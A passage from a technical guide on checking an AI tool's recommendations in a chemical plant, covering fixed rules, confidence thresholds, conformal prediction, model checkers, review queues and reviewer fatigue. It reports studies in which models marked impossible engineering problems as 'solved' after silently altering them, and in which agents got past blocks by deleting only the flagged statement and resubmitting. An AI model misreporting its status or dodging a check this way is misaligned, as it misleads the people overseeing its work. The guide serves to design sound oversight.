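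People can thus end up overriding a hard constraint that blocks necessary work, without leaving a record. With an AI tool, this takes less than 12 minutes, because an operator can type a feed of 5.2 into the control system by hand after the release software blocks it. The plant should put the most important limits in the control system too, so that they apply to people as well as to the tool. It should also count how often someone manually enters a value that the software has just blocked. Several such entries a week would suggest that the rule, the staff's understanding of it, or both need attention.

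### Override procedures

Most plants will want something between a hard constraint and a rule that operators can override freely. The simplest step is to ask operators for a reason when they override a rule. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a blood-pressure alert that doctors could override only by choosing a reason, such as "will review chart", from a list. The list also included "other", and an explanation was optional, so a hurried doctor could leave almost no information. A plant can make the reasons more useful by having the software act on them. For example, if an operator chooses "sensor fault", the software could open a repair order for that sensor.

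A stricter rule requires a second person to approve an override, which works only if that person examines the case and is free to refuse. At Zalando, a second manager approves overrides in groups that can contain thousands of products, and checks only whether the overall discount fits the country's targets. That kind of approval would be worthless for a reactor. The plant also needs to name someone who can answer at night, and a deputy in case that person does not, or it will repeat the delays of the Philadelphia trial.

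A bypass can also expire automatically. If the reactor's coolant flow meter fails, the evidence rule blocks every recommendation that relies on it, including sensible ones. Two people could let the software accept readings from a portable meter for four hours, with the feed held at 4.2 or below and the temperature trip still active. After four hours the old rule returns, and an extension needs approval from someone more senior. The software should end the bypass because people may forget to. In the German cases, more than two thirds of the people who had defeated a guard for a particular task left it defeated for automatic running as well.

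When exceptions follow a pattern, it is better to change the rule than to grant them one by one. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives examples from hospitals, including an alert that appeared whenever doctors began checking a patient's medicines before the pharmacists had finished their part. The fault lay in the alert's design, not with the doctors. Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021) suggests having a committee review new alerts after one, three and six months, including how often people override them. A high override rate is only a reason to investigate, because people also override correct rules.

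If the reactor's feed limit keeps blocking dilute feeds, engineers can add the solvent content to the rule. They should do this through management of change, with test data and with no batch waiting. Until then the limit stays at 5.0, even for the operator who is right about today's feed. For the invented plant, the choices might look like this:

| Rule | How strict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trip temperature stays at 100 °C | Hard constraint | A runaway could kill, and no batch urgently needs a higher limit |
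| Feed at most 5.0 | Hard constraint, revised when engineers have data | Same hazard; a better formula can cover the exceptions |
| Readings recent and from a working sensor | Two people, for four hours | Sensors fail, and a portable meter can stand in |
| Reactor at least 75 °C, for product quality | One person, with a reason | A mistake costs at most a batch |
| Stopping the feed | No rule may block it | Waiting may be worse than a lost batch |

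## Confidence thresholds and second models

Fixed rules miss some harmful recommendations, but an engineer who reviewed all 1,000 recommendations a month would spend most of that time on sound ones. With a confidence threshold, the software releases a recommendation if its estimated chance of being wrong is low enough, and otherwise sends it to a reviewer.

### When a review is worth its cost

Researchers call withholding an uncertain answer a reject option. Chow (1957) used one in designing a character-reading machine, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Under the rule in Chow (1970), a system releases an answer when the expected loss from an error is smaller than the loss from rejecting the answer. In a plant, rejecting an answer means paying a person to review it. If p is the probability of error, C the cost of an error that gets through and c the cost of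 a review, a recommendation goes to a person when pC exceeds c.

This assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If the reviewer misses a share m of the harmful recommendations, the average costs are

release: pC

review: c + pmC

Review is cheaper when

p(1 − m)C > c, or p > c / ((1 − m)C)

Suppose a review costs $100 and the reviewer misses 20% of harmful recommendations. If a harmful recommendation that goes uncaught costs $100,000, review is worth it when the probability that a recommendation is harmful exceeds 100 / (0.8 × 100,000) = 0.00125, or one in 800. If it costs $1,000, the threshold is 0.125, or one in eight.

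The threshold for review rises when the reviewer misses more errors. If an error would cost $100,000 and the reviewer misses 90% of errors, a $100 review is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 0.01. A recommendation with a 0.005 chance of error is as risky as before, but this reviewer catches too few errors to justify the $100, so the plant needs a better check.

The formula also leaves out the cost of rejecting sound recommendations. If reviewers reject 5% of them, at a loss of $1,000 each, every review costs about $50 more and the threshold rises from 0.00125 to about 0.0019. The formula requires a dollar value for an escape, so it suits scrap and lost batches better than injuries. The reactor's scheme sends any recommendation that could injure someone to a named engineer, whatever its score.

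### How much evidence a low threshold needs

Before the plant releases any group of $100,000 recommendations without review, it needs evidence that fewer than one in 800 of them is wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. For p = 0.00125, the plant needs about 2,400 consecutive error-free cases to support the claim with 95% confidence. If one error turns up, the plant needs about 3,800 cases in total. For p = 0.125, about 24 error-free cases are enough.

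If 100 recommendations a month fall into the group, collecting 2,400 cases takes two years. Someone also has to check whether each one was sound, which costs $240,000 at $100 a review. If the reviewer misses 20% of the errors, the plant needs 3,000 reviews that find no errors to support the same claim. The count starts again when the vendor updates the model.

Few plants will ever collect this much evidence. The reactor's scheme therefore applies the confidence threshold only in tier 2, where mistakes do little harm. It sends every tier 3 recommendation to an engineer, whatever its confidence, because a mistake in that tier could spoil a batch or damage equipment.

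### Calibration and the share released

Calibration is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a tool is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 recommendations it makes with 90% confidence are sound.

Besides being well calibrated, confidence scores have to be lower for harmful recommendations than for sound ones. Since 950 of the reactor's 1,000 recommendations are sound, a tool that gave all of them a confidence of 95% would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate the sound recommendations from the harmful ones.

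Suppose engineers go back over a month's recommendations and group them by the tool's confidence:

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Harmful | Error rate | If an escape costs $1,000 | If an escape costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | Release | Review |
| 95% to 99% | 300 | 7 | 2.3% | Release | Review |
| 90% to 95% | 150 | 11 | 7.3% | Release | Review |
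| Below 90% | 150 | 30 | 20% | Review | Review |

If releasing a harmful recommendation costs little, the plant releases 850 recommendations without review, of which 20 are harmful. Releasing only the highest-confidence group would cut the error rate among released recommendations from 2.4% to 0.5%, but engineers would have to do 450 more reviews each month. If releasing a harmful recommendation is expensive, even the highest-confidence group has four times the permitted error rate.

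The plant has to judge each group by its own error rate. In the bottom group, 20% of recommendations are harmful, which is above the 12.5% limit for cheap escapes, so the plant should not release that group even though the average over all 1,000 recommendations is only 5%.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off if the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. The reactor's engineers could set one threshold for feed changes and another for coolant changes, if they have enough past cases of each.

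### Unclear cases and unfamiliar ones

A model can be wrong because a case is ambiguous or because it is unlike anything in the training data. When a model withholds a prediction for the first reason, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call it ambiguity rejection in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, and they call the second novelty rejection. An ambiguous case can arise when nobody measures the solvent content of a reactor's feed, because identical readings can then precede a safe batch or an overheated one. More data of the same kind won't resolve the ambiguity. Novel cases include a feed rate the plant has never run and readings from a broken sensor.

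Unfamiliar cases and ambiguous cases need different software. A separate filter can compare each new case with the training data and stop unfamiliar ones. This filter works with any tool, but it ignores the tool's output, so engineers typically use it only for unfamiliar cases. To catch ambiguous cases, the software needs information from the tool, usually a confidence score, and is only as good as that score. Developers can also build rejection into the model itself. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, this can work better but requires extensive knowledge of the model, which a plant that buys its tool from a vendor is unlikely to have.

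### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's prediction into a range with a chosen success rate. Suppose a model predicts a reactor's peak temperature after each change. Engineers take 99 past changes that were not used to train the model and measure the error in each prediction. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, which is, say, 3 °C. A new prediction of 86 °C then becomes a range from 83 to 89 °C. The whole range is below the 90 °C limit, so the software releases the recommendation. A prediction of 88 °C gives a range from 85 to 91 °C, so that recommendation goes to an engineer.

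In general, with n past cases and a tolerated failure rate α, the engineers take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The range will then contain the true value in at least a fraction 1 − α of new cases, even if the model is poor, although a poor model will produce wide ranges.

This guarantee holds only if the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally probable. A tool that searches for better settings can break this condition, because the search favours settings where the model's prediction is too optimistic. The success rate is also an average over all cases, so a 90% range could hold for 95% of routine changes but only half of the unusual ones.

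Conformal methods can correct for a language model's overconfidence. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) had models answer estimation questions with ranges that should contain the true value 99% of the time. The ranges contained it 65% of the time on average. A conformal adjustment raised this to 99%, at least for questions like those in the test.

### Learning to defer

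With a threshold, routing depends only on how likely the tool is to be wrong. With learning to defer, it also depends on how likely the reviewer is to catch the error. Developers train the routing software on past decisions by both the tool and the reviewer, so that p and m in the formula vary from case to case.

Suppose two recommendations each have a 2% chance of being wrong, an uncaught error would cost $10,000, and an operator's review costs $100. The first recommendation depends on the condition of a pump, where operators miss 20% of errors. Reviewing it saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $160 on average, which is more than the review costs. The second depends on how fast heat builds up, where operators miss 90% of errors, so a review saves only $20 on average. The routing software should send the second recommendation to a process engineer or a simulation instead.

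The method needs records of what operators decide on all kinds of cases. If operators have only seen recommendations with low scores, nobody knows how well they would judge the others. A plant therefore has to send them a random sample of high-scoring recommendations too.

### When the material, tooling or product changes

All these methods use past cases to predict new ones. Suppose the plant switches to a raw material with an impurity that speeds up the reaction. The tool's scores look the same, but recommendations with 95% confidence may now be wrong 20% of the time. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) notes that first attempts to use a fixed threshold under this kind of drift brought no significant improvement. A 2026 survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, reports that language models are less well calibrated on complex tasks and on tasks unlike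 their training data.

Conformal prediction still adds 3 °C to each side of the prediction, even if the reactor now runs 7 °C hotter than predicted. The old cases and the new one are no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer holds. Learning to defer relies on records of how both the tool and the operators performed, and neither set still applies, since the new material may be as new to the operators as to the tool.

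A new mould or product has the same effect, and engineers usually know about it beforehand. The plant can have the change automatically trigger review of every recommendation until there are enough new cases. For a tier 2 threshold of 0.125, that takes about 24 error-free cases. A 90% conformal range needs at least nine, though with so few, the single largest error sets the range. Gradual changes, such as cutting-tool wear, don't trigger this review, so to notice them someone has to keep checking a random sample of the recommendations that the software releases.

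### Whether language models can rate themselves

An engineer can ask a language model how sure it is, but the reply is more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models have learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right when they do. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) supports part of this. The researchers found a signal inside the models that tracks accuracy well but was almost unrelated to the models' stated confidence. They were able to use the signal to correct the stated confidence, but a plant that uses a model over the internet usually cannot do this because it has no access to the model's internals.

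Calibration varies by model. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Those answers had an average confidence of about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. With a 90% threshold, a plant would release nearly everything at an error rate of about 18%, which is too high even for escapes that cost $1,000. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same questions and became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

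Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found them overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. This pattern is especially bad for a plant because the confidence threshold sends easy cases to the reviewer and lets hard ones through.

A better or newer model doesn't reliably fix poor calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, and two models did better than the human tester. Part of the cause seems to be the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that this training makes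 calibration significantly worse.

Most of these studies used general questions with known answers. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to engineering. One model, GLM-4-32B, was overconfident in most cases, and calibration varied across models and confidence levels. None of these studies measured confidence in machine settings or design changes, so a plant cannot take a threshold from the literature. It has to compare the tool's confidence scores with the outcomes of the tool's recommendations, as in the table above.

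### Impossible problems that models report as solved

Some tools report a status instead of a percentage. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether such a status is reliable by giving 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems about beams, a thin strip, turbine disks and shrink-fitted parts. Each pair had a valid problem and a copy made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. Two independent solvers had to agree on every numerical answer to one part in a million. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions did not warn them that a problem might be flawed.

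One problem concerned a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but not hold it down. Under the given loads, the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version of the problem included a gauge reading that showed the end moving down by 2.84 mm. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 flagged the reading as inconsistent with the mechanics, set it aside, did the calculation with the end lifted, and reported the problem as solved.

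Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject a flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, and 11 answered a corrected version of the problem. Six of those 11 disclosed the correction in the structured part of the reply, and the other five only in the running text. An engineer reading the whole reply would have seen the flaw, but software that read only the status would have released all 12.

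Three other models rejected all 30 flawed problems. Across all 14 models, those that solved more valid problems generally also rejected more flawed ones, but models with similar solving scores could differ widely in how many flawed problems they rejected. GPT-5.5 solved 16 problems from a separate set of 25 valid ones and rejected 28 of the 30 flawed ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only seven.

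Yang and Wang then retested four Anthropic models with a different answer format. The models could report "flawed" instead of "cannot solve", and had to name and explain the defect.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected: old format | New format | Valid problems solved: old format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
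| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The new format helped a lot with flawed problems, but three of the models solved fewer valid problems when using it. A plant that adds a "flawed" option should therefore test the tool on both flawed and valid problems.

The retest also showed how quickly such a test can go out of date. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs. About a day later, with the same instructions, it rejected 12. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its results vary more than the three earlier runs had shown.

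The study has limits. Eight of the 12 missed rejections involved the beam and its gauge, and it is natural to set aside a contradictory gauge reading. AI raters judged whether replies mentioned the flaw, and no human expert checked them. The models also had no calculation software, which an engineering tool normally would have. Still, the result is a reason not to release a recommendation on its status alone. Release software can at least require the tool to list every input it changed or ignored, and send the recommendation to an engineer if the list isn't empty.

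### A second model as checker

If a tool's own confidence is unreliable, a second model might judge its recommendations more accurately. As with any other gate, the second model's value depends on how many harmful recommendations it misses and how many sound ones it flags.

In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) measured both on engineering requirements, which are statements of what a system must do. Their main set contained 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Three evaluators agreed on which ones were ambiguous, incomplete, unnecessary or otherwise defective. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic then assessed the same requirements, 100 times each.

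Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found a median of 33% of the defects and falsely flagged 11% of the points that had no defect. OpenAI's GPT-5 found 47% and falsely flagged 24%. The later GPT-5.5 found only 30%. If a checker for the reactor performed like Opus 4.7, it would flag about 17 of the 50 harmful recommendations, miss the other 33, and falsely flag about 105 of the 950 sound ones.

Results also varied between runs of the same model, with Opus 4.7 finding anywhere from 13% to 50% of the defects. It missed every unnecessary requirement in all 100 runs and typically missed 89% of the incorrect ones. Judging whether a requirement is needed or correct takes knowledge of the system's purpose, while ambiguity shows in the wording. The models generally did better on a second set of much poorer requirements, where GPT-5 found 61% of the defects and falsely flagged about 3%, so such a checker is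 most useful for crude errors. The researchers used a simple prompt without examples. A specialised checker might do better, but they did not test one.

Irrelevant information can sway a checker. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had models choose the better of two pieces of code, one of which had a label unrelated to whether the code worked. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, was right 61% of the time on one task when the correct code came first. That figure rose to 87% when the correct code was labeled as a refined version, but the model was right only 17% of the time when the wrong code had that label.

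A GPT-based judge was much more accurate, but labels also affected its verdicts. It picked the correct software test 77.5% of the time without a label, and 62.5% of the time when a label credited the correct test to a well-known model. The same kind of label had the opposite effect on code repair, raising accuracy slightly from 82.9% to 86.3%.

A plant can reduce this effect by removing the tool's name, its stated confidence and its praise of its own proposal before the checker sees the recommendation. The plant should also send the recommendation to a person whenever the checker gives no usable verdict. One of the open models that Zhao and colleagues tried answered in the required format only about 44% of the time.

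### Fixed rules with and without a model checker

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) directly compares fixed rules with a model checker in hospital record-keeping. Six AI agents wrote entries for simulated patient records. Of the 48 invented cases, 43 also had a version with a misleading document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body. Each agent worked through all 91 versions under three arrangements. In the first, the software checked only basic matters such as the agent's permissions. The second added 11 fixed rules, for example that a cited report must exist and be current. The third also had a language model compare each entry with the patient's documents.

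| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error | Blocked actions that were really wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | No blocks |
| Fixed rules | 16.7% | 71 of 196 |
| Fixed rules and model checker | 13.2% | 191 of 595 |

The rules and the checker each cut serious errors by about three percentage points, though the data for the rules alone are also compatible with no effect. Together, the rules and the checker removed about a third of the errors. About two thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. This did little harm in the simulation, because the agents could revise a blocked entry and try again. In a plant that sends each blocked recommendation to a person, the unnecessary blocks would take up most of the reviewer's time.

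Most of the remaining errors did not come from missing information. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of attempts, equally often in those with and without a serious error, and more than half of the false written statements cited it. A rule can confirm that a letter exists and concerns the right patient, but not that its author named the correct side. Rules for the reactor have the same weakness if a shift log wrongly records that someone has cleaned the cooling jacket. Using a larger model to check two of the agents did not reduce errors further.

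A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 attempts that had at least one justified block. Sometimes the agent had removed only the statement that triggered the block and resubmitted the rest. The cases were synthetic and the results averaged over six agents were exploratory, so the percentages won't apply to a factory. The study gives a reason to use a model checker alongside fixed rules, because the two catch different errors, but not in place of a reviewer.

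### Errors that models share

A second model helps only where it doesn't make the same mistake as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

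Models from the same company shared more errors, so buying the checker from another vendor helps somewhat. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A plant that picks the two best models may therefore get two that make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

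Adding models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option in 87% of cases on average and could outvote those that were right. The questions were about law, but errors shared in this way can also defeat a majority vote in engineering.

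Models can also make the same error with high confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found this among OpenAI and Anthropic models, though it used only 46 questions. All four models it compared got six of the questions wrong. Agreement between a tool and its checker is therefore a weak reason to skip review.

A plant can measure the overlap by running both models on past cases with known outcomes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases where at least one model is wrong and calculates how often both give the same wrong answer. Suppose the reactor tool and its checker are each wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and make the same mistake in 20. At least one is wrong in 80 cases, so the overlap is 25%. The checker is right 95% of the time, but it would approve at least 20 of the tool's 50 harmful recommendations.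 If its errors were unrelated to the tool's, it would approve only two or three on average.

A check that uses different information is more likely to catch those 20. If the tool recommends a higher feed rate because it has misread how much heat the reaction gives off, a second language model with the same documents may misread it too. A heat balance calculated from the measured coolant flow and temperatures does not depend on those documents.

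## Review queues, workload and rare errors

A recommendation waits for a human reviewer when a fixed rule, a confidence threshold or a checker cannot settle it. The number of recommendations waiting affects how carefully the reviewer can examine each one. Whether the reviewer notices a harmful recommendation also depends on how often they see one.

### Building the queue

The reactor's queue receives every tier 3 recommendation, tier 2 recommendations with low confidence scores, and anything a checker flagged or could not read. The software should record why each item was queued, because a flagged sensor reading and a low score need different checks. It should also send pump questions to an operator and heat questions to a process engineer, as a learning-to-defer system would.

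The reviewer of the proposal to raise the feed from 4.0 to 4.6 cubic metres an hour needs to see both values, the last value a person approved, the current coolant temperature, the predicted peak temperature of 86 °C next to the 90 °C limit, and any versions of the proposal that the software blocked.

Reviewing proposals in order of arrival works poorly if one that loses its value in ten minutes sits behind one that could wait a week. The plant can sort by deadline first and by possible harm second. Old items should gradually move up the queue, or some will never reach the front.

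The deadline for review depends on how long the readings behind a proposal stay accurate. If the coolant warms during the afternoon, the maximum feed falls, and a proposed feed of 4.6 that was safe at noon may be unsafe by four o'clock. After the reviewer approves a proposal, the software should run the fixed rules again on fresh readings before making the change.

### When nobody decides in time

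A plant has three options for a recommendation that reaches its deadline without a decision.

| On expiry | Where it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Changes to a process that is running safely | Blocks a remedy when doing nothing is dangerous |
| Release | Changes the plant would accept without review | Removes the check whenever reviewers are busy |
| Escalate to someone else | Serious changes with a real deadline | The second person may be just as busy |

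Default release is the most dangerous of these because it makes the amount of checking depend on the workload. If a tool submits twice as many proposals, more of them go through unread, even though nobody decided to trust it more. Escalation only delays the decision, so it also needs a final default in case nobody responds. For the feed increase, the software might give the process engineer two hours and the engineer on call another 30 minutes, then reject the proposal, which loses the plant some output. Stopping the feed after a loss of cooling shouldn't be in the queue, so the plant approved that action in advance.

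### Why a queue near capacity fails

Suppose one engineer can complete four reviews an hour. For a single reviewer, the standard formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, is

mean time in system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

Time in system includes the wait and the review. The formula assumes that recommendations arrive at random, that the engineer reviews them in order of arrival, and that review times vary widely around their average.

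| Arrivals per hour | Share of time engineer is busy | Mean time in system | Average number in system | Share taking over two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30 minutes | 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 75% | 1 hour | 3 | 14% |
| 3.8 | 95% | 5 hours | 19 | 67% |
| 3.9 | 97.5% | 10 hours | 39 | 82% |

Increasing arrivals from 3 to 3.8 an hour adds 27% to the work but makes the average delay five times as long. The engineer cannot use a quiet half hour to review proposals that have not arrived yet, and after a busy half hour has hardly any spare time to clear the backlog. Above four arrivals an hour, the queue grows without limit.

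These are long-run averages. At 3.8 arrivals an hour, a queue that starts empty can take weeks to reach them, so a short trial of a new tool may look fine. If proposals expired after two hours, the queue would be shorter and fewer than 67% would expire without a review, but many still would.

Reviewing urgent items first speeds up only those items. If 3.8 items arrive per hour, including 0.4 urgent items that go to the front of the queue, the urgent items take about half an hour on average and the others take five and a half hours. Adding a second engineer to the same queue would cut the average for all items to about 19 minutes.

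Spending less time on each review is an easier but more worrying way to shorten the queue. If the engineer spends 12 minutes on each review instead of 15, the average wait falls from five hours to 50 minutes. Reviews can get slightly shorter, and the waiting-time figures improve, without anyone deciding to check less carefully.

### What happened to software reviewers

Software companies have already faced a similar situation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it takes effect.

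Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. The share of pull requests with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

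The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before and reversed slightly fewer. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Lenient reviewing could also keep the merge rate up.

Automated review alone does not seem to solve the problem. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Those who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up. Developers found it more helpful when the organisation gave reviewing time and support, and when code authors did more checking before submitting. Only about 9% of those invited to the survey gave usable answers, and developers with the worst queues may have been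 more or less likely to reply.

The evidence from open-source AI projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that pull requests with traces of AI were typically less likely to get a human review than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

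The analogy between software and the reactor is limited. Developers can test a change automatically and usually reverse it, but nobody can reverse a spoiled batch. The company that He and colleagues studied also had many developers who could review changes, while a plant may have only two process engineers who understand the reactor. Both differences make overload more serious in a plant, although a reactor needs far fewer changes than a large code base. TechTarget expects agents to move some industrial workers towards monitoring, review and handling exceptions, but gives no figures for the workload.

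### Rare errors are easier to miss

A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss a harmful recommendation because harmful ones are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed it with searches like those for knives in luggage or tumours in X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

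Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Cancers then made up about 1% of what the radiologists saw, and they missed 30% of the added ones. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in normal work. The comparison isn't perfect, since the radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, but one would expect them to try harder with what they believed were real patients.

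People can miss most of the targets they are searching for when those targets are very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The cause seems to be that people demand more evidence before reporting a rare target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. A reviewer who does the same raises the limit on the risk score described earlier, above which a recommendation is blocked, so more harmful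 recommendations pass.

The effect may be smaller at work than in these experiments. Caruso and colleagues found it was larger when people were told after every image whether they had been right, feedback that few professionals get. Larger studies also found smaller effects, a possible sign that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Some misses are just hasty keystrokes. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) showed that misses fell when people could correct their last answer, but Chen and Howe (2016) explain in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that this does not help with difficult searches.

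The effect may not carry over from looking at images to judging a feed rate. In some tasks where people classify single items without feedback, they do the opposite when targets are rare and start counting milder cases as targets. An engineer who never hears what happened to approved recommendations might therefore become too strict. A plant has to measure whether its reviewers are becoming too strict or too lenient.

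### How better gates change the reviewer's task

The share of harmful recommendations in the review queue rises when gates release sound ones without review and falls when gates block harmful ones. With a confidence threshold of 90%, the reactor's reviewers received 150 recommendations a month, of which 30 were harmful. If engineers wrote better rules that blocked 27 of those 30 and none of the sound ones, reviewers would see three harmful recommendations among 123, and the share would fall from 20% to 2.4%.

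If the reviewers missed 20% of harmful recommendations before and miss 30% now, 0.9 a month get past them instead of 6. The better rules were worth having, but an engineer who assumed the reviewers still missed 20% would predict 0.6, a third too low. If four people share the work, each sees a harmful recommendation less than once a month.

### Attention over time

Detection also declines during long spells of watching. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the research to Mackworth's experiments, published in 1948, in which people became less likely to detect brief signals the longer they watched. One study cited in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* found a 15% fall in detection within 30 minutes of a monotonous task. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* reports that the decline is steeper when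 events come fast, the signals are faint, and people have to hold a lot in memory.

In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, radiologists mostly got better as they worked through a batch of mammograms. The paper's explanation is that a mammogram, unlike a blip on a radar screen, stays in view for as long as the radiologist wants. A written recommendation in a review queue also stays in view. An operator who watches a tool adjust the coolant and is supposed to step in when something looks wrong has a task much closer to watching radar.

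### What alarms taught process plants

Control rooms have the longest record of giving people more messages to respond to than they can handle. Adding an alarm to a modern control system costs little, so plants added thousands. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first published a guideline on alarm systems in 1999. The Energy Institute (2011), a professional body, compared the guideline's recommendations with actual figures from several industries.

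| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The recommended average is one alarm every ten minutes. According to IChemE, an alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. An operator facing 350 alarms in ten minutes has less than two seconds for each. High priority means little when a third of all alarms have it, and the same is true of urgency in a review queue where every proposal is marked urgent.

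The remedy is alarm rationalisation, in which engineers review each alarm and keep only those that require an operator to act. Progress has been slow. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) still said that the guideline may require tenfold cuts in practice, and that companies struggled to make them without leaving operators less aware of what the plant was doing. Targets now also cover the worst periods. Emerson, which sells control systems, lists a target of more than ten alarms in fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods, and advises action above 5%.

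Operators also have to handle alarms, which leaves less time for reviewing recommendations. Suppose an operator who can do four reviews an hour also gets the recommended six alarms an hour and spends three minutes on each. That leaves 42 minutes, enough for 2.8 reviews, so the operator can't keep up with three recommendations an hour, a rate that looked comfortable in the table above. The problem gets worse during an upset, because the tool reacts to the same disturbance that sets off the alarms. The formula assumes random arrivals, so it underestimates the wait then. A plant should measure the peak load from both sources together and hold back routine recommendations during an alarm flood.

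### Planted errors

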